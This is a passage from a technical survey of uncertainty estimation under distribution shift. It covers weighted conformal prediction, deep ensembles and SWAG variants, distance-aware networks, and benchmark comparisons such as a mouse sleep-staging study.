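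With nine calibration cases, k is 8. If a tenth case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so the chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine is at least 80%. The intervals therefore contain the truth at the stated rate for any model, though a bad model's large errors make them wide.

The score can also use a posterior, by dividing each error by the model's posterior standard deviation at that input. The final intervals are then wider where the model is less certain. If every standard deviation is ten times too small, every score is ten times too large, so the final intervals don't change. Conformal calibration could therefore fix the arbitrary scale of transductive dropout's intervals, but it would need calibration cases that represent the target.

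### Weights for covariate shift

When the new case comes from the target, its error is no longer equally likely to have each rank. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, account for this with the density ratio. If we saw all ten cases without knowing which one came from the target, the chance that it was any particular case would, under covariate shift, be proportional to that case's ratio. The method therefore gives each calibration error a weight equal to its case's ratio divided by the sum of all ten ratios. The new case's own error is unknown, so its weight goes to an error of infinity.

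The table shows this calculation for the straight line from the running example, with nine invented calibration cases sorted by error. The new patient is at x = 9, where the ratio is 1, which brings the sum of the ten ratios to 12.7.

| x | Error | Density ratio | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
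| 3 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 2.72 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.63 | 7.39 | 0.92 |

Ordinary split conformal prediction uses the eighth error, 0.44. The weighted version continues until the running share reaches 0.8, which happens only at the last case, so its interval is the prediction ± 0.63.

For a patient at x = 11, the average target input, the new case's ratio is 7.39 and the total rises to 19.1. The nine calibration cases now make up only 61% of the total, so the running share never reaches 0.8 and the interval covers every possible value. The same happens for any patient above about x = 10.1, or 68% of the target population. The coverage guarantee holds, but mostly because an infinite interval always contains the true value.

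An infinite interval is less misleading than an interval from a network that is extrapolating, but a doctor could not use it. Adding calibration cases helps only slowly. With 50 typical source points set aside for calibration and 90% coverage, about 60% of target patients would still get infinite intervals.

Density-ratio weights can restore coverage under milder shifts. Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, with five inputs, and resampled the test cases to create a known shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. The correct weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, and weights estimated by either of two classifiers, logistic regression or random forests (averages of many decision trees), raised it to 91.0%. The random forests sometimes gave probabilities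 of exactly 1, so the team limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Coverage varied more across splits than it did without the shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

The logistic regression had an advantage because the team created the shift with weights of exactly the form it assumes. The random forests did as well on average without this advantage, but they sometimes gave much longer intervals.

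### What the guarantee leaves out

With correct weights, weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets and target patients, but not for each kind of patient. For example, if there are equal numbers of younger and older patients, intervals that contain the true value for every younger patient but only 80% of older ones have 90% coverage overall.

A better score could not remove this flaw completely. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method that guarantees coverage at almost every input, whatever the data distribution, must give intervals of infinite expected length wherever inputs vary continuously. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) confirms that density-ratio weighting alone can leave large coverage errors at particular inputs, and redesigns the weights to reduce these errors.

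A hospital also has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) bounds the coverage for a given calibration set and finds that the unavoidable loss from the shift depends on its chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared density ratio minus one. In one example, the ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Older bounds that use the largest ratio treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller. But the region can contain only about 0.05% of source cases, so the average squared ratio is about 1.2 and the actual loss is modest. In the running example, the average squared ratio is 55, so the loss remains large even under the new bound.

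### Coverage with estimated weights

The guarantee also assumes that the weights are right. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lists the need to know the ratio exactly or approximate it well as a limitation of the method. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) cites an earlier result that the expected loss of coverage is at most the average absolute error of the estimated ratio over the source. If that error is 0.05, intervals with a stated coverage of 90% cover at least 85%.

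Large ratios are the hardest to estimate, so Wang and Goel cap them at a constant B while fitting them. Capping introduces a bias of its own, equal to the average amount by which the true ratio exceeds B:

Δ = average over the source of max(r(x) − B, 0) = 1 − average of min(r(x), B)

The second form contains only capped ratios, so the data can give a stable estimate of it. To get a coverage of 0.9, the method then sets the target to 0.9 + Δ, plus a margin for estimation error.

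In one of Wang and Goel's examples, the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the ratio is 1/(2√x). The average squared ratio is infinite, but Δ is only 1/(4B), so a cap of 10 reduces coverage by 2.5 percentage points. In the running example, a cap of 10 gives a Δ of 0.28, so getting 90% coverage would require a target above 100%. A cap of 50 gives a Δ of 0.09, so the target would be 99%, which is too high for 50 calibration points.

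Wang and Goel tested the method on wildlife camera photographs, with new camera locations as the target domain and a desired coverage of 80%. Over 30 trials, ordinary conformal prediction covered too little. Weighted conformal prediction averaged close to 80% with or without the cap, but the capped version varied less between trials. Setting the cap B to 40 or 80 gave clear undercoverage. They recommend choosing B by a bound on the estimation error because cross-validation is unstable here. New locations can also have different animals, which would break the covariate shift assumption, but the results don't show how much this mattered.

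*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) provides bootstrap corrections, which use resampling to estimate how far coverage may fall short. It also provides a test of the covariate shift assumption, though any such test requires some target labels.

### Weights for label shift

Under label shift the correct weight depends on the label:

w(y) = (target frequency of y) / (source frequency of y)

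In the pneumonia example from the beginning, w is 50 for patients with the disease and 0.95 for the rest. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with the version of weighted conformal prediction that uses these weights. Two papers from 2026 combine it with a Bayesian predictive distribution, using the negative log predictive density as the score.

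Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, asks whether the correction should go into the posterior or into the finished predictions. The obvious way to change the posterior is to multiply the likelihood of each source case by w(yᵢ). This does nothing, because the product of these weights is the same number for every θ and cancels when the posterior is scaled to add up to one. (Shimodaira's weights don't cancel, because they are exponents.)

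Choi's alternative starts from what θ implies about the target. By Bayes' rule,

p_T(y | x, θ) = p_S(y | x, θ) w(y) / Z(x, θ)

where S and T stand for source and target, and Z(x, θ) is the sum or integral of p_S(y | x, θ) w(y) over all labels. Z depends on θ, so it doesn't cancel. The corrected posterior is

p(θ | D) × ∏ᵢ 1/Z(xᵢ, θ)

Choi calls this a pseudo-posterior because it treats source labels as if they had come from the target. Suppose that, for some X-rays, the chance of pneumonia is 2% in the source and 52% in the target. A θ that fits the source gives 2%, and the formula for p_T correctly converts this to 52%. But the pseudo-posterior is computed from source labels, only 2% of which are positive for these X-rays, so it gives more weight to a θ whose converted probability is 2%. With a flexible model and many labels, this cancels the correction.

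#### Correcting before or after training

The other option is to leave the posterior unchanged, multiply the predictive distribution by w(y) and rescale the result. Choi studies a linear model with normal noise and weights proportional to exp(βy), where β sets the size of the shift. Here the correction moves the centre of the prediction by β times the predictive variance and leaves its width unchanged.

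Choi compared the two options on simulated data with β known, at a target coverage of 90%. With five features and 2,000 training labels, ordinary conformal intervals fell to 83.9% coverage at β = 0.6. The weighted intervals kept 90% coverage with every score, and correcting the finished predictions gave the narrowest intervals.

With 50 features and only 50 labels, the order reversed. At β = 0.6, the average interval width was 11.5 after correcting the finished predictions and 6.6 after correcting the posterior. Choi recommends correcting the posterior in such cases, but a simpler method in the same experiment, the uncorrected score with a weighted quantile, gave nearly the same widths as the corrected posterior. The X-ray example would lead us to expect this, because changing the posterior cancels most of the shift in the predictions and leaves something close to the original model. The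 experiment is therefore stronger evidence against correcting the finished predictions when labels are scarce than for using the pseudo-posterior.

Correcting the predictions failed there because the predictive variance averaged about 6.4, most of it epistemic. The correction moved the average prediction by 0.6 × 6.4 = 3.8, but the true shift was 0.6 times the noise variance of 1. Choi states that all the method's assumptions held in this experiment, including that the model's overall distribution of labels matches the source. But a model with an average predictive variance of 6.4 can't have satisfied that assumption, because the simulated labels had a variance of only about 1.5.

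#### Label weights from predicted labels

In *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested correcting finished predictions on measured data, where they had to estimate the weights. They predicted the water solubility of 9,982 compounds using Bayesian linear regression on features from a pretrained chemical model, and resampled the test compounds to favour poorly soluble ones. To estimate β without target labels, they trained a classifier to distinguish the source labels from the model's predictions for the target compounds.

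The values in the table are averages over 1,000 random splits, with a target coverage of 90%. Both methods use the same weighted quantile and differ only in the score. Lengths are in units of log solubility.

| β | Coverage, uncorrected score | Coverage, corrected score | Length, uncorrected | Length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| −0.3 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 4.60 | 4.36 |
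| −0.5 | 0.880 | 0.884 | 5.74 | 4.98 |

The corrected score shortened the intervals by 13% at the strongest shift, with slightly better coverage. This result, obtained with about 4,000 training compounds, agrees with Choi's first experiment. A score based on the absolute error alone gave slightly longer intervals than the uncorrected Bayesian score did, so most of the improvement came from the shift correction and very little from using a posterior.

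Average coverage fell for every score as the shift grew. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the predicted labels, which become less accurate under stronger shifts. The model predicts as if the old label frequencies still applied, so its predictions tend to understate how much those frequencies have changed. Coverage also varied considerably across splits. At β = −0.5, the corrected score's coverage had a standard deviation of 0.038, so a chemist with a single data set could easily get intervals that cover 85% of compounds instead of the intended 90%.

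## Ensembles and distance-aware networks

In their standard forms, deep ensembles and distance-aware networks estimate uncertainty from labelled source data, without using target inputs or a density ratio. The researchers in the opening medical case could therefore train either one before they knew which country would use it. An ensemble gives high uncertainty when its separately trained networks disagree, while a distance-aware network does so when an input is far from the training data.

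### Training and averaging

The usual method for building a deep ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The method trains several copies of one network, five by default, on all the source data. Each copy starts from different random weights and is trained on the cases in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the copies' probabilities. Older ensembles often trained each member on a random resample of the data, but this made the networks worse, perhaps because a resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

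For numerical labels, each network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x))

The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' σ² plus the variance of their μ, which is the law of total variance again. For class labels, the split uses entropy:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Suppose one network in an ensemble gives a patient a 90% chance of dying and another gives the same patient 30%. Their average prediction is 60%, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The networks' own entropies are 0.325 and 0.611, which average 0.468. The difference, 0.205, measures how much the networks disagree. Researchers usually interpret the average of the networks' entropies as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

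### One basin or several

Training from a random start ends in one of many basins, regions of weight space where the loss is low. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether different basins contain different functions by counting how often two networks predicted different classes for the same image. They compared predictions instead of weights because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, while networks from separate starts disagreed much more.

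Networks can disagree because they are inaccurate, so Fort and colleagues divided each network's disagreement rate by its error rate. A network that disagrees with a reference network on 8% of images scores 0.8 if it is 90% accurate, but only 0.4 if it is 80% accurate. The researchers also sampled networks around a single trained one by deleting random units, moving its weights in random directions, and fitting normal distributions to its recent weights. Networks trained from separate starts combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of these samples, and their advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

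Most approximations to the posterior that need little compute stay in one basin because they are built around a single trained network. MC dropout deletes units from that network. A Laplace approximation centres a normal distribution on the trained weights, and its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior there. If the curvature along some weight is 400, and the weight doesn't interact with the others, its standard deviation is 1/√400 = 0.05, regardless of any good solutions elsewhere. The full curvature matrix is too large to compute for a big network, so practical versions often apply the approximation only to the last layer.

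SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) continues training after the network has converged, with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving around the basin. It then fits a normal distribution to the weights collected. Sørensen and colleagues give the covariance as half the sum of two parts, one with a separate variance for each weight and one that captures how the most recently collected weights varied together.

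Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, combine SWAG with a deep ensemble. Their method, MultiSWAG, fits a SWAG distribution around each of several separately trained networks and weights the distributions equally. In the running example, if two networks predict 3.5 and 5.5 at x = 13 and predictions within each basin have a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance there is 0.09 for a single SWAG distribution, 1 for an ensemble of the two networks, and 1.09 for MultiSWAG. Nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty here comes from the difference between basins.

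### Whether an ensemble is approximately Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. Bayesian averaging assumes that one parameter setting is right and averages only because the data haven't yet identified which. They argued that an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which can help even if no single member is right.

Wilson and Izmailov reply that this describes some ensembles but not deep ones. The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and fit the same labels, so with enough data they should converge on the same predictions, as a posterior would. Wilson and Izmailov add that the goal is an accurate posterior predictive distribution, and that a few networks from different basins contribute more to it than many similar samples from one basin. On a one-dimensional problem, they used 200 HMC chains to closely approximate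 the exact predictive distribution. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this reference than mean-field inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data.

One weakness of the Bayesian reading is that an ensemble weights its members equally. The posterior weights a basin by the probability it contains, while an ensemble in effect weights it by how often training ends there. If one of two basins contains 90% of the posterior probability but training reaches both equally often, the ensemble still gives each half the weight.

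The HMC results on corrupted images are a more serious difficulty. Weights on dead pixels stay random under the exact posterior, but weight decay brings them near zero in every member of an ordinary ensemble. This departure from Bayesian inference makes the ensemble more robust on corrupted images.

Anchored ensembling, a method by Pearce and colleagues that Gillis and Trappenberg describe, can remove this departure. During training, it pulls each member's weights towards that member's own random draw from the prior. No other term in the loss affects a weight on a dead pixel, so the weight settles at the value drawn for it. Across members, such weights therefore follow the prior, as Bayes' rule requires. The ensemble would presumably also acquire some of HMC's trouble with corrupted images.

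### When the members agree and are wrong

The extreme case is an ensemble of straight lines fitted to the running example. Squared error has a single minimum there, so every random start leads to the same line. Ten members would all make the same error at x = 11, with no disagreement between them. Neural networks have many minima, but a shared architecture can still favour one way of extrapolating. For example, ReLU networks all continue in straight lines far enough from the data.

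Errors in the shared training labels affect every ensemble member, whatever its architecture. If the source registry had recorded deaths at home as survivals, every member would learn risks that are too low, and adding members would only make the average more stable.

Shared pretraining probably has a similar effect. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) recounts a finding by Frankle and colleagues that when copies of a network share the early part of training and then see the data in different orders, the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, so they are in the same basin. Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model share much more of their training, and they also inherit any gaps in its features.

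BatchEnsemble shares most of the weights on purpose. Each layer has one weight matrix W, and member k uses

Wₖ = W ∘ (rₖsₖᵀ)

where rₖ and sₖ are vectors belonging to that member and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need 1,008,000 weights instead of 4 million.

This saving can remove nearly all of the disagreement. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured disagreement with the entropy formula. On heavily corrupted images, disagreement averaged 0.176 for a deep ensemble, 0.088 for MC dropout and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the better BatchEnsemble results reported in earlier work largely to bigger networks and longer training.

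*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion using tabular and time-series data. On a shifted version of a Californian data set, BatchEnsemble's epistemic variance averaged 0.073, compared with 0.386 for a deep ensemble. Both had a typical error of about 0.18, or 0.03 when squared, while their total variances averaged 0.111 and 0.417. BatchEnsemble's smaller disagreement therefore brought its total variance closer to the squared error, so more disagreement under shift isn't always better. However, a few extreme inputs could dominate these averages.

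### Disagreement in large networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from the fact that averages over larger groups of networks vary less. If single networks' predictions for an input have a standard deviation of 0.20, the averages of separate groups of twelve networks have a standard deviation of 0.20/√12, or 0.06. Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of increasing size and treated each group's average as one member of an ensemble. As the groups grew, the members disagreed less on pictures of house numbers, and their disagreement became a slightly worse signal that those pictures were unfamiliar.

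A user who compares all 24 networks individually in that experiment loses no information. But Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over many internal parts in the same way, which would hide their differences from anyone who sees only the output. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same.

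To look for hidden diversity in one wide network, Kirsch trained ten masks that each kept a different selection of its weights. The resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as a real ensemble of equally wide networks. This fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. The sub-networks' averaged prediction was also worse than the original network at detecting clothing.

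Kirsch also links the collapse to a theory of infinitely wide networks, but the claim that all random starts lead to the same function under this theory is too strong. In the standard version, a trained network keeps part of its random starting function wherever the labels don't determine the output, so some disagreement remains unless the networks start with outputs near zero.

Disagreement can shrink without making the ranking worse. In the digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at separating clothing from digits. But Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment he reproduced, found much worse detection with wider networks on CIFAR-10. In either case, a hospital that refers patients when disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold would have to choose a new threshold after enlarging its networks.

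### Whether one larger network does as well

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) begins with how disagreement between networks contributes to accuracy. In the earlier example, two networks gave a patient a 90% and a 30% chance of dying, so the ensemble predicts 60%. If the patient dies, the networks' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, while the ensemble's is 0.16. If the patient survives, the average is 0.45 and the ensemble's error is 0.36. Either way, the ensemble's error is lower than the average by 0.09, the variance of the two predictions.

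A single larger network can provide much the same improvement as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that had the same overall Brier score. Their per-image gains over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Across many architectures, ensembles also did about as well on shifted images as one would expect from a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images.

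They also tested whether disagreement between ensemble members detects shift. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, but so was each member's own uncertainty. When they compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same, whereas exact Bayesian inference should give more disagreement on the shifted images. They conclude that the members are not true posterior samples, and advise caution in using an ensemble to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

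The shifted images in these tests showed the same classes as the training images, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects. Ensembles are still useful, since a single network that matches one can be hard to find and train. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that pushing large networks to disagree often makes their ensembles worse.

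### Training networks to disagree on target inputs

Ensemble members trained from different random starts may all miss the alternative explanation that matters in the target domain. Suppose high PSA and advanced tumours nearly always occur together in the source records, but not in the target country. Every member might learn to rely on PSA, although a model based on tumour stage would fit the source labels equally well. Training the networks to disagree on unlabelled target inputs can lead some of them to use tumour stage instead.

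Pagliardini and colleagues do this in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) by training networks one after another. The first trains normally. For a two-class problem, let p₁ be its fixed prediction for a target input and p₂ the second network's prediction. The second network minimises

loss on source labels + α × (average over target inputs of −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂])

The expression in square brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions differ. If p₁ is 0.95, the penalty is 2.35 when p₂ is also 0.95, 0.69 when p₂ is 0.5 and 0.10 when p₂ is 0.05.

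The link with a variance penalty becomes clear if we write μ for the average of p₁ and p₂ and v for their variance. The bracket then equals

2μ(1 − μ) + 2v

so the penalty falls as the variance at target inputs rises, as in transductive dropout. But transductive dropout also penalises variance at source inputs, while here only the source labels keep the networks in agreement there. The preferred variance therefore doesn't follow the density ratio. Where no source labels restrain it, the second network should simply contradict the first.

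That can make the averaged probability inaccurate. If the first network predicts a 10% chance of death for a patient, the penalty is lowest when the second predicts 100%, which makes the average 55%. For a group of patients whose true risk is 10%, the disagreement correctly shows that the source data don't determine the answer, but 55% is a poor estimate of their risk.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a gentler penalty. Its network has several output layers on top of shared features, and the method penalises the mutual information between their predictions on target data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about another. This favours independent predictions over opposite ones, because if two outputs always contradict each other, each can be inferred from the other. The method then uses a few target labels to choose the best output.

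In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Tifrea and colleagues train each member of an ensemble to assign all the unlabelled inputs to one arbitrary class, with a different class for each member. They stop training early, while the members still assign the correct class to inputs that resemble the labelled data. The members then disagree mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

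### Distance-aware networks

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) uses a single network. As Gillis and Trappenberg explain, it replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so the score's variance s² grows as an input's features move away from those of the training data. It then shrinks the score to allow for that variance. A common formula for two classes is

adjusted score = score/√(1 + πs²/8)

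A score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95. With a variance of 16, the adjusted score is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75.

All of this depends on the earlier layers keeping unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. SNGP encourages them to do so with spectral normalisation, which limits the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. An upper limit on stretching can't prevent shrinking, since a matrix of zeros would satisfy it. The protection comes from combining it with residual connections, in which a layer adds a change g(x) to its input and outputs x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs, and c is less than 1, then

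(1 − c) × distance before ≤ distance after ≤ (1 + c) × distance before

This rules out the kind of fold in the input axis that could hide extrapolation in Jean and colleagues' model.

The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance to 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of its original size. Layers that reduce the number of features or average over an image may not preserve distances at all. In feature collapse, the features of an unfamiliar input end up among those of familiar inputs. The Gaussian process then gives the unfamiliar input a low variance, and the network can make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

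Preserving distance also helps only if the distance reflects differences that matter for the label. An irrelevant laboratory code would still place every British patient far from the others, while a small change in one blood test could matter a great deal for the label but barely change the distance.

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) uses the same kind of normalised features but trains a Gaussian process on them by deep kernel learning, the approach Jean and colleagues used. To reduce computation, it summarises the training data with a small set of learned reference points. Density uncertainty layers, which Park and Blei proposed in 2023, work throughout the network instead of only at the end. Each layer adds randomness that grows with the energy of its input, a score that is high where the training data are sparse. For a normal density fitted to the source inputs in the running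 example, the energy is (x − 7)²/8, which is 0.5 at x = 9 and 4.5 at x = 13.

Distance-aware networks base their uncertainty only on the source data, so they avoid transductive dropout's problem with groups that are rare in both populations. But each network learns one set of features, so its uncertainty can't account for the different features another network might have learned. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Postels and colleagues showing that the reliability of such single-pass estimates depends heavily on architecture and training choices.

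### What the methods cost

The table gives approximate resource use as a multiple of what one ordinary network needs. M is the number of members, S the number of samples drawn for each prediction, and R the number of recent weight vectors that SWAG keeps for its covariance.

| Method | Training | Memory | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1 | 1 | S |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus measuring the curvature | 1, plus a last-layer covariance | Slightly over 1 |
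| SWAG | 1, plus collecting weights | R + 2 | S |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M |
| MultiSWAG | M, plus collecting weights | M × (R + 2) | M × S |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 to M | Slightly over 1 | M, in one batch |
| SNGP and DUE | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 |
| Density uncertainty layers | Over 1 | Over 1 | S |

Wilson and Izmailov count no extra training time for MultiSWAG, presumably because collecting weights can replace the last part of ordinary training. Prediction takes more computation. They drew 20 samples from each SWAG distribution, so five networks would require 100 forward passes per patient. Their MultiSWA variant averages the collected weights in each basin into one network, which reduces the total to five passes.

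BatchEnsemble saves memory but little arithmetic, because each member still processes its own copy of the input. During training, the user can either give every member the whole batch, which takes about as much arithmetic as training M networks, or divide the batch among them, so that each member trains on only a fraction of the data at every step.

*Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) argues that deep ensembles can be more efficient than single models if the later members run only when the earlier ones leave a decision in doubt. In an ensemble of five networks, if the first is enough for 80% of patients and the other four run for the rest, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 passes per patient. Domain shift is likely to leave more decisions in doubt. If the first network is enough for only 40% of patients, the average rises to 3.4.

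## Measured comparisons under shift

A deep ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training as one network, so it should predict clearly better on shifted data to justify the extra computation. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption increased, and deep ensembles were among the most robust methods. Recalibrating a trained network on source data worked well without a shift but fell behind other methods as the shift grew.

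*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann and colleagues, 2023) studied more realistic shifts. According to Sørensen and colleagues' summary, methods that average over several basins often improved accuracy and calibration, but the size of the gain depended on the task and architecture. Five comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of when the gain is large.

### Sleep stages in new laboratories

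Sørensen and colleagues published the most detailed of the five, a sleep study, in October 2026. Their networks label each four-second window of an electrical recording as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The source data were 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, or about 3.65 million labelled windows. The team tested the networks on 36 more recordings of the same kind and on five shifted cohorts.

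| Cohort | Recordings | Main difference from the source |
|---|---|---|
| NT1 | 28 | Mice with narcolepsy |
| SPINDLE-A | 4 | Laboratory |
| SPINDLE-D | 6 | Laboratory |
| SPINDLE-B | 4 | Laboratory and genotype |
| SPINDLE-C | 8 | Laboratory and species (rats) |

The cohorts may also differ in recording equipment, electrode placement and labelling rules. If two laboratories label the same signal differently, p(y | x) has changed, so the comparison does not test pure covariate shift. It is still close to what happens when a laboratory downloads and uses someone else's model.

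The study compares nine approximations, including SWA, SGLD and VGD, with a point estimate and with temperature scaling. SWA is the single-basin version of MultiSWA, with one averaged network. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) adds random noise to each training step and treats the later weights as posterior samples. VGD (variational gradient descent) fits a normal distribution whose variance is fixed in advance, which favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly.

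Sørensen and colleagues ran every method on two architectures, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. U-Sleep is adapted from human sleep scoring, and CNN-GRU combines convolutional layers with a recurrent layer that carries information from one window to the next. The table gives averages over the five shifted cohorts, with Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | Log density, U-Sleep | Brier, U-Sleep | Log density, CNN-GRU | Brier, CNN-GRU |
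|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −0.481 | 24.2 | −0.423 | 21.5 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.460 | 23.9 | −0.396 | 21.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.481 | 24.2 | −0.423 | 21.5 |
| VGD | −0.473 | 25.7 | −0.356 | 18.8 |
| SWA | −0.435 | 21.7 | −0.396 | 21.2 |
| Mean-field | −0.415 | 22.6 | −0.390 | 20.2 |
| SWAG | −0.376 | 19.8 | −0.361 | 19.5 |
| SGLD | −0.362 | 19.4 | −0.375 | 19.7 |
| MultiSWA | −0.315 | 16.6 | −0.382 | 20.9 |
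| MultiSWAG | −0.311 | 16.5 | −0.352 | 19.3 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.299 | 16.2 | −0.347 | 18.7 |

With U-Sleep, the deep ensemble improved log predictive density by 0.182, almost nine times as much as temperature scaling did. This raised the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct sleep stage from 0.62 to 0.74. Temperature scaling can correct scores that are too large everywhere, because it divides them all by a single constant, so most of the networks' miscalibration had some other cause.

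Last-layer Laplace left the results unchanged to three decimal places. With millions of labelled windows, the posterior over the last layer's weights is probably so narrow that each sample gives nearly the same network. The method does not account for uncertainty about the features in earlier layers.

With CNN-GRU, the ensemble's gain was only 0.076, less than half its gain with U-Sleep, and the methods ranked differently. VGD rose from barely better than a point estimate to third place, while MultiSWA fell from third to sixth. VGD's result with U-Sleep varied widely between training runs (95% interval ±0.202), so one or two bad runs could explain why it did poorly there.

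The methods were much closer together on ordinary recordings, where U-Sleep's log predictive density was −0.186 for the point estimate and −0.142 for the deep ensemble. Mean-field inference scored −0.213, worse than the point estimate, so a laboratory that chose its method on held-out source data would have rejected it, even though it did better than the point estimate on the shifted recordings.

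### How much the sleep results can bear

The study's intervals are much narrower for ensembles, at ±0.019 for the U-Sleep ensemble against ±0.149 for the point estimate. Averaging ten networks does reduce the variation between runs, but Sørensen and colleagues warn that the ensemble intervals probably understate that variation. They formed their 100 ensembles by drawing ten networks at a time, with replacement, from a single pool of 20. A typical draw contains about eight different networks and has about three in common with any other draw, so the ensembles are more alike than independently trained ones would be.

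The intervals also leave out variation between animals. Each cohort counts equally in the average, so each of the four SPINDLE-A recordings has seven times the weight of a narcolepsy recording. One unusual rat or badly placed electrode could change the result, and retraining the networks would not reveal the problem.

Which method performs best depends on how the results from the cohorts are combined. The deep ensemble has the best average log predictive density with both architectures. But when Sørensen and colleagues ranked all the models within each shifted cohort and averaged the ranks, MultiSWAG came first with an average rank of 4.7, ahead of the ensemble at 6.2. The two measures can disagree when a method is slightly behind in most cohorts but far ahead in one or two, since the large leads raise its average density but do little for its average rank.

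### Using the uncertainty as a warning

Good probabilities should also help a laboratory find recordings that need to be checked again. Sørensen and colleagues tested whether the entropy of the averaged prediction could identify recordings from a shifted cohort, windows spoiled by artefacts, and windows on which two human scorers disagreed. The table gives the AUROC for each task, with U-Sleep before the slash and CNN-GRU after it. Spindle, an older program that combines a convolutional network with a hidden Markov model, has one figure per task.

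| Method | Shifted recording | Artefact | Scorers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| SGLD | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.76 |
| MultiSWA | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Spindle | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

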